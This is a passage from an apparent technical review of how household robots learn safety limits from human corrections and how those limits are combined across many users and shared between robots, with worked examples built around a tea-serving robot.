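### How the robot's record changes the feedback

People also adjust to the robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm putting coloured shapes into matching holes, and correct it by hand. Each person watched 64 attempts. The robot was set to succeed in 75% of them for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half.

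The researchers also varied how readable the motion was. A predictable arm took the short, efficient path. A legible arm exaggerated its path so that its target was clear early, and an illegible arm first headed towards the wrong holes. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, although it was following a fixed plan.

| Measure | Robot reported as poor | Robot reported as good |
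| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path still to go at the correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path still to go at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

People corrected the good robot earlier than the poor one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it more and correct it later. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

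However, these results don't fit the paper's figures for the attempts that people left alone, of which 4.1% were failures for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one. The poor robot was set to fail 48 times and succeed 16 times. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, they left about five failures and 16 successes alone, so failures should make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation for the good robot gives 1%. Swapping the two labels gives 3.7% and 8.5%, which are close to the published figures. The researchers may therefore have mixed up the two conditions in their analysis, in which case people were more lenient with the good robot, as they first predicted. Without the raw data, we can safely conclude that a robot's record changes how readily people correct it, but we can't tell in which direction.

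Even that weaker conclusion is a problem for learning from silence. A robot that gets better as it learns changes its owner's habits, so silence can mean something different in the tenth week than it did in the first. Poletti and colleagues' formula, for example, has a constant for how readily a person presses stop, and that constant would need to change over time.

Readable motion had no detectable effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed. The difference in timing between the two robots appeared only when the motion was predictable or legible. People who pushed harder tended to place the shape more precisely, but the link was weak. Each combination of conditions had only ten people. The timing analysis also treated every correction as independent, even though many came from the same person, so it probably overstates how certain the timing results are.

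### What the timing reveals

If people step in for a reason, the moment they choose may help a robot work out what they want. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* examines 3,585 corrections from 120 people supervising the same shape-sorting task. Most corrections came late, with only 6.5% made before the arm had covered 70% of its path.

The method estimates where the person wants the arm to go by combining two probabilities for each possible goal:

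P(goal | when, where) ∝ P(when | goal)^0.8 · P(where | goal)^0.2

"When" is the moment the person steps in. "Where" is the place they take hold of the gripper and the direction they first move it. Suppose the owner of the tea robot grabs the arm, and the first movement fits two coasters equally well. The robot had just turned away from the left one, so a correction at this moment is four times as likely if the left coaster is the goal. Raising this ratio to the power 0.8 gives odds of about 3 to 1, so the left coaster gets a probability of 75%.

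On real corrections from the first 90% of the path, using both kinds of evidence worked better than using either alone. When the researchers included last-moment corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go of the gripper, because people released it almost exactly at the goal. So timing can help a robot respond sooner to a correction, but in this simple task it didn't help the robot learn more precisely which positions were acceptable, and a limit requires that precision.

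Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn 876 corrections from the same dataset into comparisons, and train a network to score each moment so that the scores agree with them. The comparisons come from both sides of the intervention:

- After it, each of 30 points along the corrected path should score higher than the matching point on the path the robot had planned.
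- Before it, each moment should score higher than the next, on the assumption that things got steadily worse until the person stepped in.

The "after" comparisons were better for estimating the goal. The mismatch between the estimated and true goals was 0.07, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.16 for the "before" comparisons and 0.70 for a version that compared whole paths. The "before" comparisons were better for predicting when a correction would come, with an average error of 0.9 seconds against 1.2. Combining the two did well at both, and worked about as well for people whose corrections the network hadn't seen.

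The scores carry over to new people, which is promising for sharing, though everyone in the dataset was doing the same task with the same goals. The training also used the true goals, which a household robot wouldn't have, and nobody has yet used the scores to control a robot. Learning limits from the scores is also difficult, because a score that falls as the mug nears the laptop doesn't show where the forbidden area starts. The "before" rule also lowers the scores of all steps leading to a correction, including harmless ones across an empty kitchen.

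### Learning a rule that nobody taught

A well-timed correction can still teach a robot the wrong thing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that carries a cup at the wrong angle. A person pushes the arm to turn the cup upright, and the push also moves the cup away from the table. The robot's features include distance from the table but not the cup's angle, so it infers that the person cares about that distance. As further pushes change this false rule, the robot's path starts to swing about. Researchers call this unintended learning.

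Losey and colleagues' remedy, which lets each push change only one weight, doesn't help here. It selects the feature that the push affected most, but only from the features the robot knows, and the right one isn't among them.

Giving the robot more features creates another problem, because several may change together. In one experiment in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, a cup stood beside a laptop and only the laptop mattered. When the researchers made examples by moving the arm away, none of the four models tested learned that the laptop was the reason. When they kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right rule. The researchers made all the examples themselves, so it isn't clear whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop.

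### Estimating how well the robot understands a push

Bobu and colleagues' answer is for the robot to check whether anything it knows about explains the push. They start from a common model of how people choose a push u:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp( −β · C_θ(u) )

Here θ is a set of weights on the known features, and C_θ(u) is the cost of the resulting path to someone with those weights, plus the effort of pushing. β measures how reliably the person chooses low-cost pushes. If β is 0, the pushes are random, and if β is very large, the person always picks the best push. Earlier methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it and treat a low value as a sign that the robot is missing something.

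Checking every θ would take too long during a task, so for corrections they use a shortcut:

β̂ = k / ( 2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) )

The push u* is the gentlest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The constant k is the number of values needed to describe a push, and λ is the weight on effort. If someone pushes the arm straight down to bring the cup closer to the table, nearly all the effort goes into changing that distance, so u and u* are similar and β̂ is high. If someone twists the cup upright, most of the effort doesn't change the distance.

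To illustrate with invented numbers, let k = 2 and λ = 1. If a person gives a downward push of size 3 when 2.8 would have been enough, then β̂ = 2 / (2 × (3² − 2.8²)) = 0.86. If they give a twist of size 3 when a push of size 1 would have changed the distance as much, then β̂ = 2 / (2 × (3² − 1²)) = 0.125.

The robot then changes its weights by

θ_new = θ_old − α · w · [ Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R) ]

This is the 2017 update based on the bent path, with a minus sign because the weights now measure cost. The new factor w is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. The robot learns as before if w is 1 and learns nothing if w is 0. To connect β̂ with w, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew which pushes the known features could explain. Those pushes had significantly higher values of β̂ (p = 0.002). The other pushes still changed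 the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned false rules.

Another 12 people corrected a real robot arm that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature people were trying to correct. The researchers compared a robot that estimated β with one that kept it fixed. They measured regret, the gap between the features of the path the robot took and those of the path it should have taken.

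When the robot lacked the feature, regret was significantly lower with estimated β (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no detectable difference (p = 0.999), so the extra caution didn't noticeably hold back ordinary learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning with estimated β, but didn't think the robot understood the task any better. This makes sense, because a low β̂ stops the robot from learning a false rule about the table but doesn't teach it to keep the cup upright.

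The robot can make the estimate after a single push, whereas Xie and colleagues need many corrections to check their candidate limits. The robot still has to decide what to do with a push it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask or, in some settings, ignore the push and carry on. Carrying on is risky if the push was about a limit, because the person may have been protecting something that the robot has no feature for.

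### What a high β can hide

The method catches pushes that the known features explain poorly, but it misses those that happen to fit a wrong explanation. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide an arm carrying coffee while keeping it away from their own body, which wasn't on the robot's list of features. From one starting position, some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, which was on the list, and the robot became confident that these people wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants took a shorter path past the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. A robot with a single owner might never see those other paths.

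Adding features makes such coincidences more likely, since a robot with thousands of possible explanations will usually find one that fits. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation and see no remedy except a large and varied set of corrections.

The method can also reject good teaching, because it can't distinguish a missing feature from a person who doesn't push the way the model expects. When the researchers asked people to keep a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the robot's cost function favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration left the robot unsure of a feature it already had, although all 12 together were enough to resolve this. The robot might learn very little from someone with a tremor or a weak grip.

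The check cannot detect a teacher who is consistent but mistaken. Suppose an owner wrongly believes that steam from a mug will damage a laptop two metres away, and pushes the robot's arm firmly and directly away from the laptop every time. The push is efficient and the robot's model includes the relevant feature, so β̂ is high. Further pushes from the same owner strengthen the rule, because β measures how well the robot can explain the person's actions, not whether the person is right.

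## Combining feedback from many people

Feedback from other people can correct an owner who is consistently wrong. If one owner in 100 believes that steam ruins a laptop two metres away, the other 99 will let the robot pass, and a robot that learns from all of them can disregard the exception. But it could also disregard an owner who has a good reason that nobody else has. The maker has to choose a rule for combining the feedback, and that choice can decide which limit the fleet ends up with, even if every correction is honest.

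### Majority, veto and separate rules

Suppose 100 households have shown their tea robots whether the robots may leave a hot drink on the low table by the sofa. In 92, people allow it because they like having the drink within reach. The other eight have toddlers who could pull the mug over, so the parents forbid it. If the maker follows the majority, the robots will leave hot drinks on low tables in all 100 homes, because a majority vote doesn't take into account how much harm the objectors are trying to prevent.

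The maker could instead ban anything that any household bans. This protects the toddlers, but it turns every mistaken objection into a rule for everyone. If each of 100 users has a 1% chance of wrongly banning a harmless action, the fleet has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of losing that action. Out of 50 harmless actions, it would lose about 32. With 10,000 users, it would lose practically all of them. Keeping the risk for each action at 5% at that scale would require an error rate of about 1 in 200,000 instead of 1%.

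A maker might therefore require at least five objections out of 100. If people make mistakes independently, this lowers the chance of a mistaken ban from 63% to 0.3%. The eight families would still get their limit, but four families with an equally good reason would not.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) discusses a compromise from voting theory for cases where protecting minorities matters more than pleasing the majority. Roughly, a group that makes up x% of the voters can veto x% of the options. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) applies the idea to policies, where the options form a polytope like the one in Pronovost and colleagues' analysis of stops, and a group can veto a share of the polytope's volume.

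A veto proportional to a group's size works less well for limits, because there may be more dangerous options than the group can veto. Eight households in 100 could rule out about 8% of the places where a robot might put a drink. If 20% of all such places are within a toddler's reach, more than half of the dangerous ones could still be allowed.

Keeping a separate rule for each household avoids both faults. The families with toddlers get their limit, everyone else keeps the low table, and a mistaken ban affects only one home. But the robots then need much more data, because a correction in one home no longer protects the others. A robot may put a hot mug in front of a toddler before its own family has had a chance to correct it.

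The maker can ask people in advance, which takes effort too. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) has each user go through 20 scenarios before the robot starts work, five for each of four kinds of conflict. One kind is a second person trying to give the robot orders. The user chooses a response and says how urgent the situation is, and GPT-4o later uses these answers to predict what the user would want. The paper doesn't report how often the predictions are right. With one user in each of 10,000 homes, the 20 scenarios would require 200,000 responses, before adding separate rules for different rooms or family members.

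An easier option is to share rules between similar homes. For example, the maker could apply the rule "no hot drinks on low tables" to every home with a toddler, but only if the data include which homes have one.

### What a single reward does with disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data. For example, a household's toddler is hidden context if the maker records only which of two places each household preferred.

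Engineers usually fit one reward to all such comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every option a has a single score u(a), and that people choose a over b with this probability:

P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / ( exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)) )

The model treats disagreement as noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the options, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, which is also a well-known voting rule:

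BC(a) = [ p(a, b₁) + p(a, b₂) + … + p(a, bₙ) ] / n

Here p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people prefer a to b. The sum runs over all n options, including a itself, with p(a, a) set to ½.

To see the effect, suppose a fifth of households have toddlers and the robot can leave the drink in three places. The scores are invented.

| Place | Score without a toddler (80%) | Score with a toddler (20%) | Average score | Borda count |
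| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low table | 3 | −100 | −17.6 | 0.70 |
| High shelf | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| Kitchen counter | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.23 |

The low table wins 80% of its comparisons with each of the other places, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.70. The fitted reward ranks it first, although it has by far the worst average. Changing the −100 to 0 would not change this ranking, since a comparison records only which place was preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a college admissions chatbot is trained on its users' approval. Most of the students using it are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs.

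The ranking also depends on which other options people compared. Suppose the maker adds three more places. Every household likes them less than the high shelf, but families with toddlers still prefer them to the low table. The low table's Borda count is now 0.75 and the shelf's is 0.78, so the robot uses the shelf, even though nobody has changed their mind about either place.

People can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If half of the households without toddlers falsely ranked the shelf last, the shelf's count would drop to 0.52 and the low table would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that anyone whose feedback goes into such a reward may have a reason to misreport.

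Their own method gives each option a range of scores rather than a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree for a reason missing from the data. A cautious robot could judge each place by the bottom of its range, which would count heavily against the low table. The researchers tried this on chatbot data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harm. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A version of their method that judged answers by the bottom 1% of the range did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

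The method can show that people disagree, but not whether the minority is protecting a child or is just fussy. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average score from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving the most extreme preferences the most weight could be dangerous, which is the same problem the veto rule has.

### When everyone shares the limit

People's goals may differ much more than their limits. Owners may want their tea in different rooms and at different speeds, while none of them wants it spilled on a child. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to extract this common part from mixed feedback and use it in new tasks. They split each person's reward in two:

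r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

The hidden context z stands for the kind of person giving the feedback. Only the personal part, r_user, depends on z. The shared part, r_share, is −K for an unsafe action and 0 for any other.

If K is large enough, everybody ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. Suppose a delivery takes L steps and each person's personal reward for a step is between −M and M. Choosing an unsafe delivery over a safe one can then raise a person's personal total by at most 2LM, from −LM to LM. If K is above 2LM, the penalty for even one unsafe action is larger than that gain. For 10 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, any K above 20 is enough. Since everybody then ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones, a single reward fitted to everybody's comparisons does too.

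This result applies only to limits that everybody holds. The ban on low tables isn't one of them, because 80% of the households attach no penalty to low tables. In Lin and Brown's terms, the ban belongs to the personal part of the reward, where a large enough group can override it.

They also work out how large that group has to be. Take two trajectories that some people rank one way and others the opposite way. Call the total number of trajectories T, and let N be the smallest number that the large group places between any such disputed pair. Each member of the group gives their preferred trajectory a lead of at least N + 1 wins over the other one. Each person outside the group can give the other trajectory a lead of at most T − 1, by ranking it first and its rival last. If the group supplies a share p of the data, its order must prevail when

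p(N + 1) > (1 − p)(T − 1), which is the same as p > (T − 1) / (N + T)

With 10 trajectories and at least three others ranked between any disputed pair, the condition is 4p > 9(1 − p), so the threshold is 9/13, or about 69%. Above that threshold, the fitted reward ranks all 10 trajectories exactly as the large group does, regardless of the rest of the data. If disputed trajectories can be neighbours in the group's ranking, N is 0 and the threshold rises to 90%. These are worst cases, and a group with a smaller share can still dominate if the others also disagree among themselves.

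The same formula explains the table of places for the tea. With three places and N = 0, the threshold is 67%, and the households without toddlers exceed it at 80%. With six places, the threshold rises to 83%, so their ranking is no longer guaranteed to win, and the shelf did overtake the low table.

### Combining skills instead of rewards

The obvious way to use the fitted reward in a new task is to add it to the task's own reward, weighted by ω. Lin and Brown point out that the right ω is hard to find, and that the fitted reward also contains the goals of whoever supplied the most data. A robot sent to the bedroom might be drawn towards the kitchen because most people wanted their tea there.

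They combine behaviours instead:

1. A neural network looks at a set of comparisons that all come from one person, 16 in the experiments, and works out a code for what that person seems to want.
2. The robot learns to act on each code. The result is a range of skills, such as going to the kitchen or going to the bedroom, each in a way that somebody would approve of.
3. For a new task, a second policy chooses a skill at every step. Its training rewards progress on the task and includes no information about safety, though it does discourage unusual codes.

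Since everybody avoids the unsafe actions, every skill should avoid them, and so should any sequence of skills. Learned skills are never perfect, so Lin and Brown also prove a bound on violations. If a trajectory has at most m stretches, each using one skill, and each skill falls at most δ short of the best possible score, the expected number of violations is at most mδ/K, where K is the penalty for a violation. With five stretches, a shortfall of 2 and a penalty of 10, the bound is an average of one violation per trajectory.

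They tested this on six simulated tasks. In one, a ball had to reach a target without entering any of six hazardous areas. In others, simulated bodies had to move in a given direction without breaking a speed limit. The table shows averages over the six tasks. Rewards are scaled so that random behaviour earns 0 and a method that knows the true limit earns 1. Violations are relative to a robot that considers only the task.

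| Method | Task reward | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| True limit known | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Reward learned from comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Reward learned from mixed comparisons, ω = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, version that learns a reward first (Safe-VPL) | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, version that learns actions directly (Safe-CPL) | 0.92 | 0.02 |

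The skills kept most of the task reward and prevented nearly all the violations. Their advantage over the mixed reward looks modest here, but ω = 0.5 was a fairly good choice for the mixed reward, which led to 0.35 violations when averaged over ten values of ω. In the task with the hazardous areas, Safe-VPL had 0.17 violations, more than the 0.10 for the mixed reward with ω = 0.5, while Safe-CPL had 0.07. Asking people about safety separately worked best, so a maker who can do that may not need the skills.

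Lin and Brown then had one group supply ten times as much data as each of the others, which is 91% of the data with two groups and 77% with four. For the mixed reward, averaged over ω, the task reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and violations rose from 0.35 to 0.45. When the mixed reward had a high weight, the robot stayed safe but did well only on tasks that suited the largest group. The skills hardly changed on average, with reward going from 0.92 to 0.91 and violations from 0.03 to 0.04. The worst case was a simulated running robot trained with Safe-CPL, whose violations rose from 0.03 to 0.14.

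Wrong labels did more damage. When the researchers flipped a growing share of the comparisons at random, violations increased but task performance barely changed, so an engineer who checked only whether the robot delivered the tea would miss the problem. Safety also suffered when each set held fewer comparisons from the same person. With few comparisons, the network may treat a trajectory as acceptable when the person chose it only as the less dangerous of two unsafe ones. A household robot that can't tell which family member is pushing it would have trouble collecting sets of comparisons from one person.

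If people agree about what is dangerous but tolerate different amounts of it, the method can share only the most permissive limit, because that is the only one they have in common. If three owners want clearances of 20, 30 and 50 cm around a laptop, all of them object to 15 cm, but only two object to 25 cm. The guarantee fails for limits on a total, such as a rule that the mug may spend at most one second above the laptop. One skill might use that second early in the delivery and another late, so a robot that switched between them could spend two seconds there.

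All the users in these experiments were simulated. A program labelled the comparisons using reward functions that contained the same safety penalty for every user, so the shared limit was built into the tests. The penalty was 10, well below the bound in the proof. In the task with the hazardous areas, for example, users' comparisons covered 16 steps with a personal reward of up to 1, so the proof requires a penalty K above 32. The good results show that the bound is stricter than necessary, at least when the labels are this clean. Lin and Brown say it remains an open question whether real feedback contains such a common limit.

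### Conflicts within one household

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a benchmark of household situations in which no action suits everyone. In one, a robot finds water on the hallway floor and a woman crying against the wall. It can mop up the water before somebody slips or try to comfort the woman. The benchmark has 8,707 situations, each with a generated image and several possible actions, for a total of 59,612 actions. Language models wrote the situations and simulated how each person affected would react to each action.

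Han and colleagues gave these situations to ten vision-language models used in robotics. Left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and seldom chose the action that protected privacy. The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched their own choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it didn't. Random guessing would have scored about 20%. Even when a model had correctly identified which value an action served, it usually failed to switch to that action.

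So a planner's own defaults can act like an extra vote from outside the household. A family that cares more about privacy than tidiness might say so and see no change. But most of the models in the test are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the much stronger models Kim and colleagues tested followed reversed house rules almost every time. Han and colleagues also raised one of the smallest models' score in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78% by training it on their data.

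The benchmark is weaker evidence about whether people share limits. Its makers chose situations that involve conflict, so we can't use it to estimate how common conflict is, and no real residents gave their reactions. In Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' small study of sharp utensils, real people disagreed about the right rule, so people may not share a limit even when the danger is obvious.

Separate rules for each person don't help when two people want different things from one robot at the same moment. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) weigh people's reasons instead of counting votes. In their example, a robot takes an older person through physical tests of frailty, and the caregiver and the older person disagree about whether to repeat one. Each reason gets a score between 0 and 1, and supports or attacks an option. If E is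 the total support minus the total attack, the option's strength moves from its starting score towards 1 (when E is positive) or towards 0 (when E is negative) by this fraction of the distance:

E² / (1 + E²)

Suppose "repeat" and "don't repeat" both start at 0.5 (all scores here are invented). The caregiver thinks the result was unreliable (0.7), and the older person doesn't feel safe (0.5). For "repeat", E is 0.2, the fraction is 0.04 and the strength becomes 0.52. The strength of "don't repeat" becomes 0.48, so the robot repeats the test. If the robot had also noticed a risk of falling (0.8), E for "repeat" would be −0.6. The strengths would then be 0.37 for "repeat" and 0.63 for "don't repeat", so the robot would stop.

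Both people can see which reasons decided the matter, and a new reason takes effect at once, without retraining. But the method weighs a refusal instead of treating it as a limit. In the first calculation, the robot repeats a test that the person has said feels unsafe, because somebody gave the caregiver's reason a higher score. Civit and colleagues distinguish between rejecting an option and not preferring it, but they still represent a rejection as reasons that stronger ones can outweigh. To treat "I don't feel safe" as a limit, a robot would have to check for it before weighing anything else.

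### Supervisors who steer in different directions

People who take over a robot also differ in how they move it. In *IIFL*, Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) had two people supervise four robot arms that each had to push a block around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one person always pushed clockwise and the other anticlockwise. A policy that predicts a single action for each situation tends to average the two people's actions and push the block straight at the obstacle.

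Their alternative gives every possible action a score called its energy, which is low for actions like those people have taken. Left and right can then both have low energy while straight ahead has high energy, and the robot picks one of the good options. The arms also ask for help when two copies of the model differ on which actions are good. The table gives averages for three trials of each method. A reset means the block hit the obstacle or the edge of the workspace and a person had to put it back.

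| Policy | Learns from takeovers during the trial | Successes | Resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single action | No | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| Single action | Yes | 7.0 | 47.3 |
| Several good actions | No | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| Several good actions | Yes | 36.3 | 37.0 |

Keeping both routes around an obstacle greatly increased success and reduced collisions. Learning from takeovers increased success again but did not reduce collisions further, which the researchers attributed to the short trials. Averaging robots' model updates, rather than their actions, can also do harm because it can dilute a rare override.

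The two supervisors differed in style but agreed on what they thought was allowed, so it was right to keep both routes. Now suppose one person steers a mug of hot tea to the left of a laptop out of habit, and another steers left because a child is sleeping on the right. A third, who doesn't know about the child, steers right. The policy would learn that both sides are fine, and would sometimes carry the tea over the child. The recorded movements look the same whether people have different habits or one of them is enforcing a limit, so the robot would need to ask why they steered as they did.

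## Copying a learned limit to other robots

Once the maker of the tea robot has settled on a limit, it can send that limit to the other 10,000 robots as a written rule. It can also retrain the robots' policy on recordings from the whole fleet and send them the new policy, which includes the limit. In federated learning, each site trains its own copy of a shared model and sends back only the changes, so the recordings never leave the home. Each method requires something different of the receiving robot and loses a different part of what the person taught.

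| Route | What travels | What the receiver needs | What tends to get lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written rule or script | A few lines of text or code | The same terms, and sensors that can recognise what they refer to | The reason for the rule, and how many people asked for it |
| Pooled data | Recordings, then a new policy | The same cameras, joints and type of commands | Stops, and any limit that doesn't affect whether a run counts as a success |
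| Federated learning | Changes to the policy's parameters | The same network and closely matched hardware | Behaviour that only a few sites teach |

### Cindy teaches Aandy

Scheutz (2014), in *Teach One, Teach All*, describes a demonstration with two robots, Cindy and Aandy. A person asked each to pick up a medical kit, and neither knew how. The person then told Cindy to put its hand above the kit with the palm up, close its hand, and lift. From this one lesson, Cindy built a script, a short program of actions. When the person asked Cindy to tell Aandy how to do it, Cindy sent the script, and Aandy could use it at once.

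This worked because both robots ran DIARC, a control system from Scheutz's laboratory, and already knew what a medical kit was. Cindy's script also left out the handle's exact position, which would have been right only for that kit on that table.

Scheutz lists what the robots' software would need to do to support sharing on a larger scale. A robot must be able to connect to a shared store, prove it has permission to use it, and find out which other robots are connected and what they can do. Both sides must agree on formats for things like maps and words. Each item needs a description of the hardware and software it requires, such as a certain kind of hand. Robots must also be able to send items, search for them, hand heavy computation to remote machines, and replace parts of their own software while running.

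Scheutz also estimates how fast such robots could learn. If 10% of the world's 20 million service robots were connected, people taught each one a new item every day, and these 2 million lessons covered 1,000 different items, each connected robot would gain 1,000 items a day instead of one. The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, and it implies that people would teach the average item 2,000 times a day.

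Scheutz suggests that the store could delete duplicates. This loses little for skills, because one working script is enough, but duplicate limits are evidence that a rule is widely shared. If 2,000 people separately tell their robots to keep tea away from laptops, the rule looks like a norm, whereas a single request could be one person's quirk. A store of limits should therefore record how many times each limit was requested and where each request came from.

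Cindy sent a skill, rather than a norm. *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture* (Scheutz, Williams and colleagues, 2018) reports that DIARC robots can learn norms from spoken instruction. Before each action, the software checks that the action is not forbidden and would not lead to a forbidden state. The rules can depend on context, so a robot can hold a knife by the handle when using it and by the blade when handing it to someone.

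The overview also describes two small humanoid robots, Dempster and Shafer, that share several software components, including the one that stores beliefs. In one example, a person gets Shafer to stand by telling Dempster to pass on the command. DIARC therefore has most of the parts needed to share a norm, but neither paper shows a person teaching a norm to one robot and a second robot obeying it.

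### Rules that the receiver can't check

A copied limit can fail without anyone noticing if the receiving robot lacks an ability the limit depends on. Suppose a robot receives the rule "never carry hot drinks over a laptop" but can't recognise laptops or tell whether a drink is hot. The rule never takes effect, but it still appears in the robot's list, so an owner who checks will think the limit is in force. A missing ability is easier to notice when the robot has received a skill. If Aandy had no hand, for example, it would visibly fail to pick up the kit.

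A receiving robot should therefore report any condition that it can't test. Scheutz's descriptions of required hardware and software would make this possible if someone also wrote them for limits. The names in a rule need checking too. In the format used by the Yale ownership system, "Don't throw away Casey's things" has no effect in a home without a Casey, and it applies to the wrong person's things if a different Casey lives there.

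Robots with different bodies can share a limit more easily if it describes the world instead of the robot's movements. A 30 cm gap between a mug and a laptop is the same for every arm. But Xie and colleagues' limit for the watering pot applied to the arm's pose. An arm with a longer forearm would hold the pot somewhere else at the same joint angles, so the limit would be wrong for it.

Each robot has to adapt even a limit about the world to its own body and sensors. The robot in the earlier rug example had to start turning at least 10 cm from the edge, but one with a turning radius of 40 cm has to start at least 40 cm away. The second robot can work out this distance if the first sends the outline of the rug, but it will turn too late if the first sends its own map of positions to avoid instead. Similarly, an arm whose distance measurements can be off by 5 cm has to aim for 35 cm to be sure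 of keeping a distance of 30 cm.

### Few supervisors for many robots

Robots can share a learned limit by pooling their data, without anyone having to put the limit into words. The robots send their recordings to the maker, which retrains one policy on all of them and sends the new policy back. But people can't watch every robot in a large fleet, so someone has to decide which ones to watch.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score at each moment. A supervisor who becomes free goes to the robot with the highest score and stays for at least a set time. Robots with a score of zero get no help. All the robots run the same policy, and the supervisors' actions while steering become training data for it.

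In the method that did best, the highest priority goes to robots that have broken a constraint and can't continue, for instance because they have fallen over. Next come robots whose policy is most uncertain about what to do, and then those most likely to break a constraint soon. At the beginning, the method leaves stuck robots waiting, so that supervisors can spend their time on steering, which improves the policy. The researchers compared methods by the return on human effort:

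(M / N) · (total reward) / (1 + total human time)

In simulations, 10 programs that had already learned the tasks supervised 100 robots, and the method's return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. With two people supervising four real robot arms, the method still did best, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. This makes the policy look uncertain, so the robots get help they don't need.

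A method can have a high return on effort and still lead robots to break limits more often. In a task where a robot hand had to turn a cube without dropping it, the method led to more drops than some of the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues suggest that rescuing the robots promptly gave them more chances to fail at a task they couldn't yet do.

Engineers also set the constraints in this work in advance, rather than deriving them from corrections, and use the same ones for every robot. When a robot breaks one, a person performs a "hard reset", such as putting a block back on the table. The formula for collecting training data leaves these resets out, so the policy never learns from them directly. A separate network estimates the risk of breaking a constraint, but its estimates only affect which robots get help.

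When robots share supervisors, a robot may also go uncorrected because nobody is watching it. With 10 supervisors for 100 robots, at least 90 robots have no supervisor at any given moment. If one of them carries tea over a laptop with low uncertainty, its risk score is also low unless somebody has listed laptops as a constraint, so it gets no supervisor and no correction. A method that learns from the absence of corrections, like Spencer and colleagues', would count the delivery as acceptable, so the recordings need to show whether anyone was watching.

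### Ninety-six robots packing phones

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) pooled data from up to 96 robots, all two-armed AgiBot G2s. The robots learned five tasks, including folding T-shirts and assembling a stool. People corrected them only in the first stage.

That stage began with demonstrations, then continued with HG-DAgger, the takeover method described earlier, run on many robots. The policy learned from a takeover only if the run succeeded. The training program skipped the first moments of each takeover, when people tend to hesitate or jerk the controls. Takeovers raised the average success rate across the five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%.

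The program also dropped the samples that the policy fitted worst, because 5–10% of the samples had unusually large errors. The researchers acknowledge that a large error doesn't prove that the person's action was wrong. This filter could easily remove a limit. If most of the data show robots carrying tea straight to the desk, the policy will be bad at predicting a rare detour around a laptop.

In the second stage, nobody corrected the robots. Operators only marked each run as a success or a failure and set up the next one. The policy then learned as follows:

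1. The system stores the successful runs, and the policy learns to copy their actions. It never copies a failed run.
2. From each failed run, the system takes a clip of up to three seconds that finishes just before the run ended.
3. It searches the successful runs for stretches that look like the clip, comparing camera images and joint positions, and typically keeps the ten best matches.
4. It makes these stretches more likely to come up in training.

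If robots often let the lid of a box topple over, for example, the system trains the policy more on runs where the lid went on properly. When 16 robots learned to pack phones, the success rate was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% when the system chose successful stretches at random.

Packing a phone took a robot two to three minutes. It had to put the phone, a case, a manual, a cable and a charger in a box and close the box. The researchers tested each policy 120 times, 60 times on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. The policy from the first stage succeeded in 79.2% of trials. The table shows the results after the second stage.

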